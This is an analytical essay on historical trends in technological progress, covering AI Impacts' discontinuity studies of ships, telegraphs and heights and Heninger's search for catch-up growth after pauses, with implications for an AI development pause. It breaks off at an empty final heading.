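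Progress in telecommunications was just as smooth on three measures: bandwidth multiplied by distance for all technologies from 1840 to 2015, the same product for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000, and the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. The first series covers the same telegraph cables that broke the record for short messages.

A technology's fame did not reliably indicate whether it had caused a sudden jump. Penicillin caused no ten-year jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which had begun falling fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, did not raise the record rate of fire, because other guns could already fire about as fast. Neither of the two AI series, on chess and image recognition, showed a ten-year jump.

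### Why the shares are a loose upper bound

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% cannot be the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts suggests treating its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Adjusting the figure downward is right, but nobody can say by how much without a random sample of trends, which Grace lists as future work.

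The bound is also loose because missed jumps lower the share, even though choosing promising trends raises it. Seven trends had too little data to show a long-term shape, and the researchers found no discontinuity in any of them. For most of these, they were only checking whether one particular development could have been a jump. Leaving out all seven raises the share of trends with a large robust jump from 32% to about 39%. The 32% is also not the chance that a given technology will jump over any particular period, because the trends cover from a few years for image recognition to about 350,000 years for altitude, and a longer history gives more opportunity for at least one jump.

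The method can miss a jump in a short series because it needs an earlier trend for comparison. The researchers did not score a point with fewer than two earlier points, so they could not count a leap at the start of a technology. In work on slowing light, for example, the length of time a material can delay a pulse may have jumped by more than a century's worth of progress in 1994, but the earlier data were not good enough to tell.

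Gaps in the data can hide jumps. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 units a year. If it leaps to 640 in the first year and then stays there for 19 years, a complete record shows a 19-year discontinuity. If the next surviving figure is from year 20, the record shows 40 units of progress in 20 years, exactly on trend. A closely related trend can sometimes make up for missing data. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships, but it did have one for the Royal Navy's. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest. The overall record could not have been growing much faster than the navy's, so the *Great Eastern* was almost certainly far ahead of the overall trend.

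Missing data can also make a series of small steps look like one big jump. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. The researchers didn't count points they suspected of this, so they would also have left out any real jump from a badly documented period. This may partly explain why most of the discontinuities they found date from after 1800.

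## Why the choice of measure and trend decides whether a jump appears

The size of a jump can mislead because of missing data and because of the researcher's choices. To measure a jump in years of progress, a researcher has to choose a quantity, a stretch of history and a curve, and a different choice can make a jump of centuries look like ordinary progress.

### The fitted curve

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Tonnage here is an old estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The series has eleven discontinuities of ten years or more when measured against a trend that is linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, but none when measured against a hyperbola. The largest of the eleven is 77 years, for the iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* of 1860.

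A hyperbola of this kind rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers noticed that one divided by the cube of tonnage had fallen by a roughly constant amount each year, which means that

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{ct + d}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $t$ is the year and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Because $c$ is negative, $ct + d$ shrinks towards zero, which it reaches in about 1869.

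The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, which AI Impacts compared with the same warships. The navy's record was 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, and the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons in 1858. The table shows how far ahead the ship was of each of four curves drawn through the two navy figures.

| Curve | What changes by a constant amount each year | Years ahead |
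|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tonnage | About 1,790 |
| Exponential | Logarithm of tonnage | 416 |
| Gentler hyperbola | 1 ÷ tonnage | About 115 |
| AI Impacts' hyperbola | 1 ÷ tonnage cubed | 11 |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because in 1858 that hyperbola was 11 years from infinity, so a ship of a million tons would also have been 11 years ahead. The curve does better earlier in the series. HMS *Queen*, launched in 1839, was 41 years ahead of the exponential trend but only about eight years ahead of the hyperbola, which then had 30 years left to run. The navy's ships do seem to have grown faster than exponentially for a time. AI Impacts doesn't know why, and the pattern soon ended, since HMS *Inflexible* of 1876 measured only about 8,900 tons.

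The choice of curve matters much less when the jump is measured in tons than when it is measured in years. For 1858, the exponential curve gives about 3,900 tons and AI Impacts' hyperbola about 4,170, so the *Great Eastern* was between five and six times as large as either curve predicts. Readers can use that ratio to judge whether the ship was extraordinary without settling which curve is right.

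AI Impacts did not usually try curves other than straight lines and exponentials, so nobody knows how many other jumps a better fit would remove. The choice between those two also matters a great deal. AI Impacts measured seven of its ten large robust events against linear trends. The right-hand column shows the results for those seven when recalculated with exponential growth over the same earlier period.

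| Event | Years ahead of linear trend | Years ahead of exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,085 | About 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1,335 | 12 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | About 500 | 28 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | About 100 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 61 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 140 | 33 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 54 |

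When measured against exponential trends instead of linear ones, five of the seven events fall below the 100-year threshold, though all seven stay above ten years. AI Impacts had already measured the other three events, the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons, against exponential trends. About half of the ten would therefore still count as large if all were measured that way. The linear scores may still be right, because some records did grow by roughly constant amounts. But the earlier data are often too sparse to show which trend fits better, and for the Paris Gun AI Impacts gave linear and exponential trends nearly equal weight.

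The starting date of a trend can matter too. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the land speed record when it fitted one straight line to all the records. When it split the records and fitted several straight lines, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

### Dividing by a small number

The score divides each gain by the past yearly rate, so if that rate is close to zero, almost any gain counts as centuries of progress. Record heights are a good example, because AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* compares some of the same structures with different past trends.

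| Structure and series | Gain over previous record | Past rate per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, tallest ever built | 131 m | 1.4 cm | About 9,450 |
| Eiffel Tower, tallest then standing | 131 m | 2.2 m | 54 |
| Empire State Building, tallest ever built | 62 m | 3.2 m | 19 |
| Burj Khalifa, tallest building ever | 319 m | 3.4 m | 90 |

The Eiffel Tower beat the Washington Monument by 131 metres in both the series of tallest structures ever built and the series of tallest freestanding structures standing at the time. In the first series, the past rate is an average over nearly 12,000 years, and nobody set a record in most of those years. In the second, several medieval spires had been damaged and not replaced, so nineteenth-century builders could set new records at heights that others had already reached. Those records produced a recent trend of 2.2 metres a year before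 the Eiffel Tower. In the same series, Beauvais Cathedral beat the previous record by only about two metres in 1569 but scores 138 years.

Dividing by a slow rate of progress also magnifies any error in estimating that rate. If the tallest-ever record had been rising by one centimetre a year more than AI Impacts estimated, the Eiffel Tower's score would fall from 9,450 years to about 5,500. The same correction to the other series would change its 54-year score by a few months. AI Impacts classed the 54-year jump as robust but not the 9,450-year one, because the tallest-ever series showed too little continuing progress for the tower to depart from. The robustness test therefore screens out some of the most inflated scores, but it relies on a researcher's judgement.

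The transatlantic telegraph was a similarly large jump by the same test. In the data behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the fastest ships averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.21 knots a year. The first cable carried a 140-character message at an effective speed of about 455 knots. Ships improving at their earlier rate would have needed more than two thousand years to gain the extra 441 knots.

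The second cable was the bigger leap by some measures. It was about 78 times as fast as the first, which was 32 times as fast as a ship. But it scores only 1,335 years, because the first cable had raised the average past rate of progress from 0.21 to about 26 knots a year. At the ships' rate, the second cable would have scored roughly 165,000 years.

Some readers of the investigation objected that a threshold in years makes jumps hard to find in modern technologies, which improve quickly. They suggested replacing calendar years with a measure of general technological progress. This would make comparisons between centuries fairer, but the results would then depend on the measure of general progress, which is hard to construct.

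### The quantity measured

Nuclear weapons were nearly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. They were not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness, although AI Impacts describes the evidence on cost as weak. These results are compatible because

$$\frac{\text{energy}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{kilogram}} \div \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{kilogram}}.$$

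If an explosive releases 2,400 times as much energy per kilogram but also costs 2,400 times as much per kilogram, a dollar buys the same amount of energy. A mining company would care mainly about that cost, while an air force cares a lot about weight because an aircraft can carry only so much. Cost is the better measure for checking whether nuclear weapons contradict the smooth trends in the Performance Curve Database, since those are trends in cost. Critics argue that this measure misses what made the atomic bomb important, and they are right about the military consequences.

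Whether the telegraph appears as a jump also depends on the length of the message. The first cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words. At that speed a message of 1,400 words would take nine and a half days, and AI Impacts estimates that anything longer would have arrived sooner by ship. The first cable therefore represented two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate for short messages, but no progress for messages longer than about 1,400 words. This is consistent with the smooth telecommunications series, which measure capacity rather than the speed of a short message. A note added in 2023 to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), where those series appear, warns of uncorrected errors that probably don't affect the result.

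Narrow measures are more likely to show a jump. Messages could already travel quickly over land by semaphore, a chain of signalling towers within sight of one another, but semaphore could not cross an ocean. A measure restricted to messages sent across the Atlantic leaves out this earlier progress, and the researchers expected this omission to make a jump more likely.

Ballistic missiles are an extreme case because the measure, the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic, made a jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can only travel far if it starts off fast. AI Impacts calculates that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest requires about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The previous record was 288 knots, set by an aircraft. Rockets could have improved steadily for decades without affecting this record,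 and the first one with enough range would still have multiplied it by at least 24. Someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

### Gaps between measurements

Gaps in the data can create a jump, as in AI Impacts' series on book production in Western Europe. Each figure counts the books produced in the preceding hundred years, and the series has figures only every fifty or hundred years between 600 and 1800. It contains five discontinuities, four of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

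Book production was about 2.75 million in the century to 1400 and 17.6 million in the century to 1500. Until 1400 it had doubled every 104 years on average. The 6.4-fold increase that followed is 2.7 doublings, which would have taken 280 years at the old rate. It took 100 years, so the discontinuity is 180 years.

Suppose this increase had been perfectly steady. Production would have grown by 1.9% a year, and each year would have brought 2.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. A yearly series would then put no single year more than two years ahead of the trend. The 180-year jump could therefore be a change in the growth rate with no abrupt step. The printing press, which arrived during that century, probably made growth uneven, but figures a century apart can't show how uneven. AI Impacts judged none of the five jumps robust. It also found that the real price of books fell steeply after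 the invention of printing, but could not tell whether this was a substantial discontinuity because the longer trend in prices is unclear.

### Sempere's investigation and the choice of cases

In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere studied the *Great Eastern* independently and measured its length instead of its tonnage. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, and he put the discontinuity at about 40 years. Other shipbuilders took about that long to catch up. According to AI Impacts, no ship exceeded its length until 1899, its gross tonnage until 1901, or its passenger capacity until 1913.

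The ship was therefore 41, 43 or 55 years ahead, depending on the quantity, if its lead is measured by how long each record stood. These figures agree with each other far better than those in the table of fitted curves, because they don't depend on a past growth rate, but nobody can calculate them until the rest of the field has caught up. They also depend on whether anyone tries to beat the record, and the *Great Eastern* probably didn't encourage imitators, because it lost money.

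*Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), a later and broader survey of technologies, has columns for whether a technology plausibly had a discontinuity, how big it was, and whether it came at the technology's beginning. Its entry for aviation lists the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts could not have scored their flights in its airspeed series, because the series begins with them and so has no earlier trend for comparison. Sempere estimated that between 4 and 12 of 50 technologies, or 8% to 24%, had shown a big discontinuity.

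That range is below AI Impacts' figure of 32% for trends with a large robust jump. AI Impacts favored promising trends, which would explain a higher figure, but the gap doesn't measure that bias, because Sempere judged whole technologies from their histories, while AI Impacts calculated scores for particular metrics.

Critics objected more generally that anyone can make history look smooth or abrupt by choosing the technology, the period and the metric. Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a discontinuity because it progressed so fast during the Second World War, even though it went through several versions, each somewhat better than the last. AI Impacts had tried to limit the opposite abuse by excluding metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump. Its example is the number of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which jumped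 after her household found a cheap supplier.

This answers the charge of deliberate selection, but a percentage of metrics that jump still has no natural denominator, because people can invent any number of metrics for one technology. A list of technologies, such as Sempere's, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to decide whether jet and propeller aircraft are separate technologies.

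Another objection is that smooth progress may be irrelevant to people who never saw it. European ships grew over centuries, but a large one could still have shocked people in Tokugawa Japan, which had little contact with Europe. The trend data can't resolve this objection because they measure how fast a technology improved, not who knew about it.

### Why records move in steps and averages do not

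A record can rise in steps even if nobody is getting any better. Suppose that engineers make many attempts at something, and that the results vary at random with no underlying progress. The hundredth attempt is as likely to be the best so far as any of the 99 before it, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record. The expected number of records in $n$ attempts is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

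This gives about five records in the first 100 attempts and only two or three more in the next 900. Attempts 101 to 200 have an even chance of producing no record. A flat stretch followed by a step is therefore normal for a record series, and does not by itself show that work had stopped or that someone had discovered something new.

The size of the jumps between records depends on how common extreme results are. If the chance of exceeding a given level falls to a quarter each time the level doubles, one new record in four will be at least twice the old one. The average of 100 such attempts shows much smaller jumps, because each result has a weight of only one hundredth.

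Real records also reflect actual progress, but a single ship like the *Great Eastern* can still set one, however much it costs and however few people want to use it. An industry's average cost weights each product by its sales, so it includes the old models that most people are still buying. It also combines a year's sales into one figure.

A hypothetical battery industry shows how differently cost and record performance can change. Ordinary batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage and get 5% cheaper each year. The best battery on the market stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a record that has been rising by 2 a year. In year 1 a company starts selling a battery that stores 420. The gain of 220 equals 110 years of progress at the earlier rate but came in one year, so the new battery is 109 years ahead of the trend and counts as a large discontinuity. It costs $200 per kilowatt-hour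 at first and gets 20% cheaper each year.

| Year | Record (watt-hours per kilogram) | New battery's share of storage sold | Average cost per kilowatt-hour | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | $100.00 | – |
| 1 | 420 | 0.1% | $95.11 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 420 | 0.5% | $90.60 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 420 | 2% | $86.58 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 420 | 8% | $83.13 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 420 | 25% | $78.51 | 5.5% |
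| 6 | 420 | 50% | $69.52 | 11.5% |
| 7 | 420 | 75% | $56.78 | 18.3% |

In the year of the breakthrough, the average cost falls by 4.9% instead of 5%. For the next few years, the new battery slows the decline slightly because it is still the more expensive product. Its effect on cost becomes obvious only in year 6, as a bend in the curve. Even the 18.3% fall in year 7 puts the average less than three years ahead of its own past trend.

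A cost breakthrough would show up in the average sooner, but the average would still understate it. If the new battery had cost half as much as the ordinary one from the start and taken a tenth of the market in its first year, the average would have fallen by 9.75%, putting it one year ahead of the trend.

Smooth cost curves and large record jumps can therefore come from the same industry in the same year. This argument rests mostly on how the numbers are constructed, because the two collections rarely track both average cost and record performance for the same technology. The nuclear case fits the argument, since energy per weight jumped hugely while energy per dollar showed no clear jump. But the argument assumes that new products are expensive or scarce at first. If a breakthrough were cheap from the start and nearly every buyer could switch within a year, the average would jump along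 with the record.

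## Searching the two collections for catch-up growth after a pause

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched both collections for technologies that had stalled and then improved rapidly. He had to look at the graphs themselves because the existing list of discontinuities was little help. A jump that only returns a technology to its old trend scores zero on that measure.

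The question came from the worry that a pause in AI would end in a surge. Heninger explains that a surge would give safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced systems than they would have had without a pause, and give everyone else less time to get used to them. Someone sure of such a rebound might oppose a pause on safety grounds. Heninger looked for precedents because nobody is sure it would happen.

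### What counted as a precedent

Heninger looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, a pause, rapid growth and then a return to the old trend. When he found roughly this shape, he tried to learn what had caused the pause and the rapid growth. He would call the case overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had caused the rapid growth. He kept "progress" and "input" vague to include as many cases as possible. Progress could be a lower average cost, a larger output or a better record, and even a country's general industrial capacity could count as an input.

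He looked at several hundred graphs, more than the 135 curves and 38 trends in the two collections, presumably because many of the technologies have more than one graph. He gave no numerical rule for a clear trend or for rapid growth and did not list the graphs he rejected, so another researcher using the same data could disagree about borderline cases. By his account, most graphs were far from borderline. Many had no clear trend, and many others paused and then grew at the same rate as before or more slowly. When a technology did jump, the period just before the jump was more likely to show faster growth than a pause.

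He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed, whether or not either collection covered them.

### The land speed record

The closest match was the land speed record. John Cobb reached 369 mph in August 1939, and that record stood until he reached 394 mph in 1947. Craig Breedlove broke Cobb's second record in 1963 with his first jet car, and by November 1965 he had reached 600.601 mph. *Craig Breedlove sets new land-speed record* (2009) also gives this figure, as the average of two runs at about 593 and 608 mph. His car cost $250,000 and had a surplus engine from a navy jet.

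Heninger thinks the reasons fit the overhang theory. The Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed jets for aircraft. The armed forces had first claim on jet engines, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Cars with jet engines then broke the record repeatedly. In its case study, AI Impacts calculates that the record's average growth rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. The table of records gives the same rates for August 1939 to October 1964 and October 1964 to November 1965.

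Heninger fitted a trend to the years from 1920 to 1940 and noted that the recovery did not quite reach it. The table below shows the shortfall from a least-squares line through the 23 records from 1922 to 1939. The line rises by 13.9 mph a year.

| Date | Record (mph) | Trend (mph) | Shortfall (mph) | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1947 | 394 | 471 | 77 | 5.5 |
| August 1963, before the first jet record | 394 | 692 | 298 | 21 |
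| Late October 1964 | 537 | 709 | 172 | 12 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 724 | 123 | 9 |
| October 1970 | 622 | 792 | 170 | 12 |
| October 1983 | 633 | 973 | 339 | 24 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,168 | 405 | 29 |

Jet cars cut the shortfall from 298 mph to 123, which closed about 59% of the gap in a little over two years. Ten more months at 164 mph a year would have closed the rest. But the surge ended there, and by 1983 the record was further behind the trend than it had been before the first jet car. (Some accounts date Breedlove's 1963 run to September instead of August, but this moves the trend by only about 1 mph.)

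The 59% figure assumes that the trend is a straight line. A curve of constant percentage growth through the 1922 and 1939 records rises by 6% a year and reaches about 1,720 mph by November 1965, more than twice the speed of sound. Against that curve, the shortfall was about 1,110 mph before the jet cars and 1,120 mph after them, so they closed none of it. The straight line is more plausible, but even it may be too steep. The power a car needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so cars with piston engines might well have fallen behind the line in the 1940s even without a war.

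The war also explains less of the gap than it seems to. In 1947, two years after it ended, the record was 77 mph behind, about a quarter of the eventual shortfall. The rest built up between 1947 and 1963, when anyone with enough money was free to try. Cobb set his 1947 record with the same type of engine he had used in 1939.

A sporting rule may have mattered as much as the war did. Since 1924, the engine had been required to drive the wheels, and this rule helped make Breedlove's first jet record unofficial. Donald Campbell followed it in July 1964, when he reached 403 mph in *Bluebird* using a 4,000-horsepower gas turbine to drive the wheels. That was just 9 mph faster than Cobb had gone 17 years earlier. The big gains came from cars without driven wheels. This still looks something like overhang, since an outside restriction had discouraged people from using an input that already existed.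 The ban was odd, though, because drivers ignored it before officials changed it in December 1964.

Breedlove's first jet record beat Cobb's by only 13 mph. In October 1964, three drivers broke the record five times in 25 days, and those runs account for two-thirds of the rise from 407 to 601 mph. The jet engine made such speeds possible, but rivalry among the drivers probably helped to set the pace and may explain why so much of the gain came in a single month. Heninger suggests that weak incentives may also explain the long delay. The record had little strategic or economic value, and even the most expensive cars have cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

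Jet engines could also make speed records start rising much faster without a comparable pause beforehand. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) reports that the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 mph a year after that. Some of the apparent catch-up in cars may therefore be the ordinary effect of a much better engine that arrived late.

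The land speed record also had an earlier pause. It rose by about 12.4 mph a year from 1898 to January 1906, and nobody beat the 1906 speed until 1922. It then rose by 13.9 mph a year until 1939. Heninger observes that the pace was similar before and after the pause, so there was no catch-up. The First World War fell within this pause, and several of the record cars of the 1920s had aircraft engines, including the Liberty engine that the United States developed for that war. Better engines were therefore available after both wars, but only the second pause ended in a surge. The earlier case is not a clean test either, because the pause began eight years before the war.

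### Pauses with technical causes

The graph for optical fibre looked most like catch-up growth after a pause. It shows the bandwidth-distance product, which measures how much data a fibre can carry and how far. The product followed a clear trend, stalled, then rose quickly back to the old trend line and followed it for at least another decade.

Heninger did not count this as overhang because the pause came from the technology itself. Each generation of fibre systems followed an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the design nears its limits. Engineers could usually start the next generation after one major change. The fourth generation needed three changes at once, so it took longer to arrive than the others and then brought faster improvement.

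Particle accelerators developed in much the same way. Heninger sees three S-curves in the record for collision energy, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. A new type of machine, such as the cyclotron, can eventually raise the energy by several orders of magnitude, but physicists have to build a few versions before they get most of the benefit, and then progress slows again.

A chain of S-curves can therefore produce a pause followed by catch-up even while people work as hard as ever. Fibre engineers spent the flat years solving the problems that held them back, and a ban would have prevented that work. Heninger was right to set these cases aside, though the accelerator case is less certain. He explains the whole accelerator pattern by changes in design, but the first curve flattens around 1945, after many physicists had spent several years on war work, so the war may have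 lengthened that pause.

### Alcohol and nuclear power

The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and allowed them again in 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so the conditions for overhang seem to have been present. Heninger could not find production costs from both before and after the ban. The older American statistics mostly give wholesale prices for particular goods, while the later ones give total spending or total output. Continuous figures exist for industrial alcohol, but that was never banned.

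He turns to the economists Miron and Zwiebel's estimates of alcohol consumption, which show that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. He takes this as a sign that alcohol did not suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, and some may have lost the habit of drinking.

The rebound might also have been too small to see. According to figures Heninger cites, the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose by 44% from 2000 to 2023, while prices in general rose by 79%, so the real price fell by a little under 1% a year. If costs fell at a similar rate in the 1920s, 13 years of missed progress would have amounted to a cost reduction of about 12%. Even complete catch-up in 1933 would then have been hard to detect in how much people drank.

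Nuclear power differs from the other examples because the regulations that Heninger blames for its rising cost are still in force. He uses it to show that people don't expect overhang in other fields. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power argue that looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. None of them expects reactors to become a million times cheaper, as a full return to the old trend would require.

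The figure of a million comes from a line that he fitted to costs from 1963 to 1966. Extending the line from 2000 to 2023 lowers the cost by another factor of 100, which implies a fall of about 18% a year. At that rate, costs would have fallen by a factor of about 90,000 between 1966 and 2023. Actual costs have risen tenfold since the 1960s, which brings the gap to about a million. A reactor that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10,000 on the extended line.

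Heninger accepts that the trend would probably not have lasted that long. Four years of costs give only three yearly changes. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, when so short a record is extended over 57 years, error in the estimated rate contributes 19 times as much variance as all the future shocks combined. The example also tests a stronger claim than overhang requires. Overhang is the gap that better inputs would close, and nobody thinks that steel, concrete and skilled labour have become a million times cheaper. Someone who believes in overhang could consistently expect a modest rebound in nuclear power.

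One reader of the study argued that the nuclear industry may have an overhang of unused designs, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If governments relaxed the rules, this reader expected slow growth while companies rebuilt their workforce and supply chains, then faster growth, but not a full return to the old trend. Heninger's general reply to such objections was that his examples resemble overhang but differ from it in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that don't resemble it at all. That reply doesn't settle whether nuclear power has an overhang. Settling it would require companies to build the newer designs under looser rules, which the recent efforts to restart old reactors for data centres don't do.

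### His conclusion and his explanations

The study's one-word summary is "No", but Heninger is more careful in the text, saying that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon and that he knows of no good example of overhang. He still considers overhang plausible for AI and worth worrying about, but doesn't think it should be treated as the most likely result of a temporary pause. He expects progress to resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ends at all.

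Another reader asked how the answer could be "No" when the study describes the land speed record, and suggested that "0 matched, 1 barely" would be more accurate. Heninger later wrote that overhang had partially happened for land speed, but that the gains did not last and few people had put much effort into the field. The reader's wording is better because a recovery that closes more than half the gap in two years is catch-up growth by any ordinary definition, and a short answer of "No" leaves it out.

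Heninger offers three reasons why overhang might be rare, though he says this part of his study is more speculative. The first is that bans seldom end completely. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the people who won it are still there, now defending the status quo against an industry the ban has made poorer. He cites a study of closely decided state referendums, in which about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later. Since most of the policies did not last that long, the study shows that laws can persist for a long time but not that they usually become permanent.

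When governments or scientists do lift a ban, they often keep some restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Heninger does not examine how fast the research moved once it restarted, so this account of Asilomar does not test for overhang.

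Heninger's next reason is that money and people leave. New technologies often depend on investors who hope for profits later, and a ban leads those investors to look elsewhere because they can't be sure it will be temporary. Students choose other careers and experienced staff find other jobs. He thinks venture capital might return quickly after a ban, but that winning back the talent would take longer.

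The last reason is that overhang builds up only if the inputs keep improving during the pause, and they may not if the developers of the paused technology were major customers. Builders of record-breaking cars buy hardly any of the world's jet engines, so a halt in record attempts made no difference to engine makers. AI developers, by contrast, are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. Suppose the chip performance that a dollar buys normally doubles every two years. Over a five-year pause, it would increase 5.7 times. If losing its main customers halved the chip industry's rate of progress, the increase would be only 2.4 times, which would leave much less to catch up with.

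*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, takes this further, arguing that a pause would reduce investment in nearly everything AI progress depends on, including chip factories, research, software tools and the training of new staff. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so clearing the backlog after a pause might take developers almost as long as doing the work without one. A sharp rebound would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input while the others carried on.

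These explanations don't all support the same conclusion. If money, talent and inputs dwindle during a pause, there is reason to expect little catch-up however the pause ends. If bans seldom end, the main consequence is that history contains few chances to observe catch-up, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against it.

### American warships after the naval treaties

The most detailed objection concerned warships. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 led to limits on the number and size of the major powers' warships, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. A reader pointed out that the United States then built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. By the figures the reader quoted, total American naval tonnage rose 5.8-fold, from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

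The reader's case rests mainly on the carriers. If each escort carrier, a smaller and slower type, counts as 30% of a fleet carrier, the United States started the war with the equivalent of 7.3 fleet carriers and built 61 more during it. Aircraft designers had meanwhile moved from biplanes to monoplanes with much stronger engines. On this view, the treaties held back ships while the aircraft that made carriers valuable kept improving, and the navy used all that progress at once when the restriction ended.

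Heninger had not considered this example and agreed that it might be relevant. He found a dataset of naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011, which at first seemed to support the reader's point. The American navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, appeared to show overhang between the wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not.

He then consulted Bean, who writes the naval history blog *Naval Gazing*, and became convinced that the data were unreliable. They did not separate warships from support vessels, or ships in service from ships in reserve. They had the wrong years for simple facts, such as when the last battleship left service and when the first nuclear submarine entered it. Some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that there was probably no dataset for the period accurate even to within a factor of two. He was right to stop relying on these figures, but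 doing so also removes his evidence that the other navies showed no overhang.

His other reply, which doesn't depend on the data, is that an industrial country's total tonnage mostly reflects the international situation, because a government that feels threatened spends more of the national income on ships. The figures would therefore measure effort more than technology. Bean agreed that war with Japan would have led the United States to build a great many ships in any case, and doubted that it would have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945 with neither treaties nor a war.

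The timing favours this explanation, because the treaties lapsed in 1936 but the increase the reader described came after 1940. The treaties were also a poor example of a pause, since they restricted ships without stopping work on them. American designers learned to get more performance out of each ton, Britain exploited a loophole, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. A better test would be whether a ship of a given cost suddenly became much more capable after 1936, which total tonnage doesn't show.

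### Candidates proposed since 2023

Nobody seems to have replicated Heninger's search since 2023 or found a clear historical example that he missed. People have suggested several other cases, but most lack the outside pause he was looking for. One suggestion, which its proposer called probably wrong, is that printing spread quickly in Europe because the Chinese had already invented it and the method suited the short Latin alphabet much better than Chinese script. Another is the steam engine, which nobody had banned; it existed as a toy in the ancient world and became useful only after centuries of progress in metalworking and physics. If waiting a long time for better inputs counts as overhang, nearly every invention qualifies, and the idea no longer helps predict what happens after a ban.

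Patents are a more promising place to look. When the patent on an important input expires, the input's price may fall quickly, allowing manufacturers to use far more of it. A reader of the study proposed checking whether the products made from such inputs then improve faster. A patent is a legal restriction that ends completely on a date known in advance, which Heninger found to be rare among bans. But it restricts only the input, so its expiry would show how fast a product improves when an input becomes cheap, not what happens after all work on the product has stopped.

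More recent work on the subject uses models instead of historical cases. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that a leading AI developer and a trailing one both observe. In the model, the trailing developer would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it. "Catching up" here means drawing level with a rival, not returning to an earlier trend.

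The model by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to calculate a rebound in the sense used here. The computing power available to an AI developer doubles every six months, whether or not the developer is doing research. Take the case where quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed. Research capacity then doubles every year. If a certain stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed, a developer that pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of computing power finishes in month $T$, where

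$$2^{T/12} - 2^{12/12} = 2^{18/12} - 2^{0}.$$

The left-hand side is proportional to the research done after the pause, and the right-hand side to the research needed. The solution is $T = 23.2$. The developer covers the 18-month stretch in about 11 months and finishes 5 months late instead of 12, so it recovers a little over half of the lost time.

In this model, the developer can choose whether to catch up. Gan shows that after a year's pause, the developer could follow its original path exactly one year late while using an eighth of its computing power for this research instead of half, and could use the rest to make its systems safer. But the model assumes that computing power keeps growing at the old rate throughout the pause, which Heninger doubted.

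## How much the search can prove about overhang

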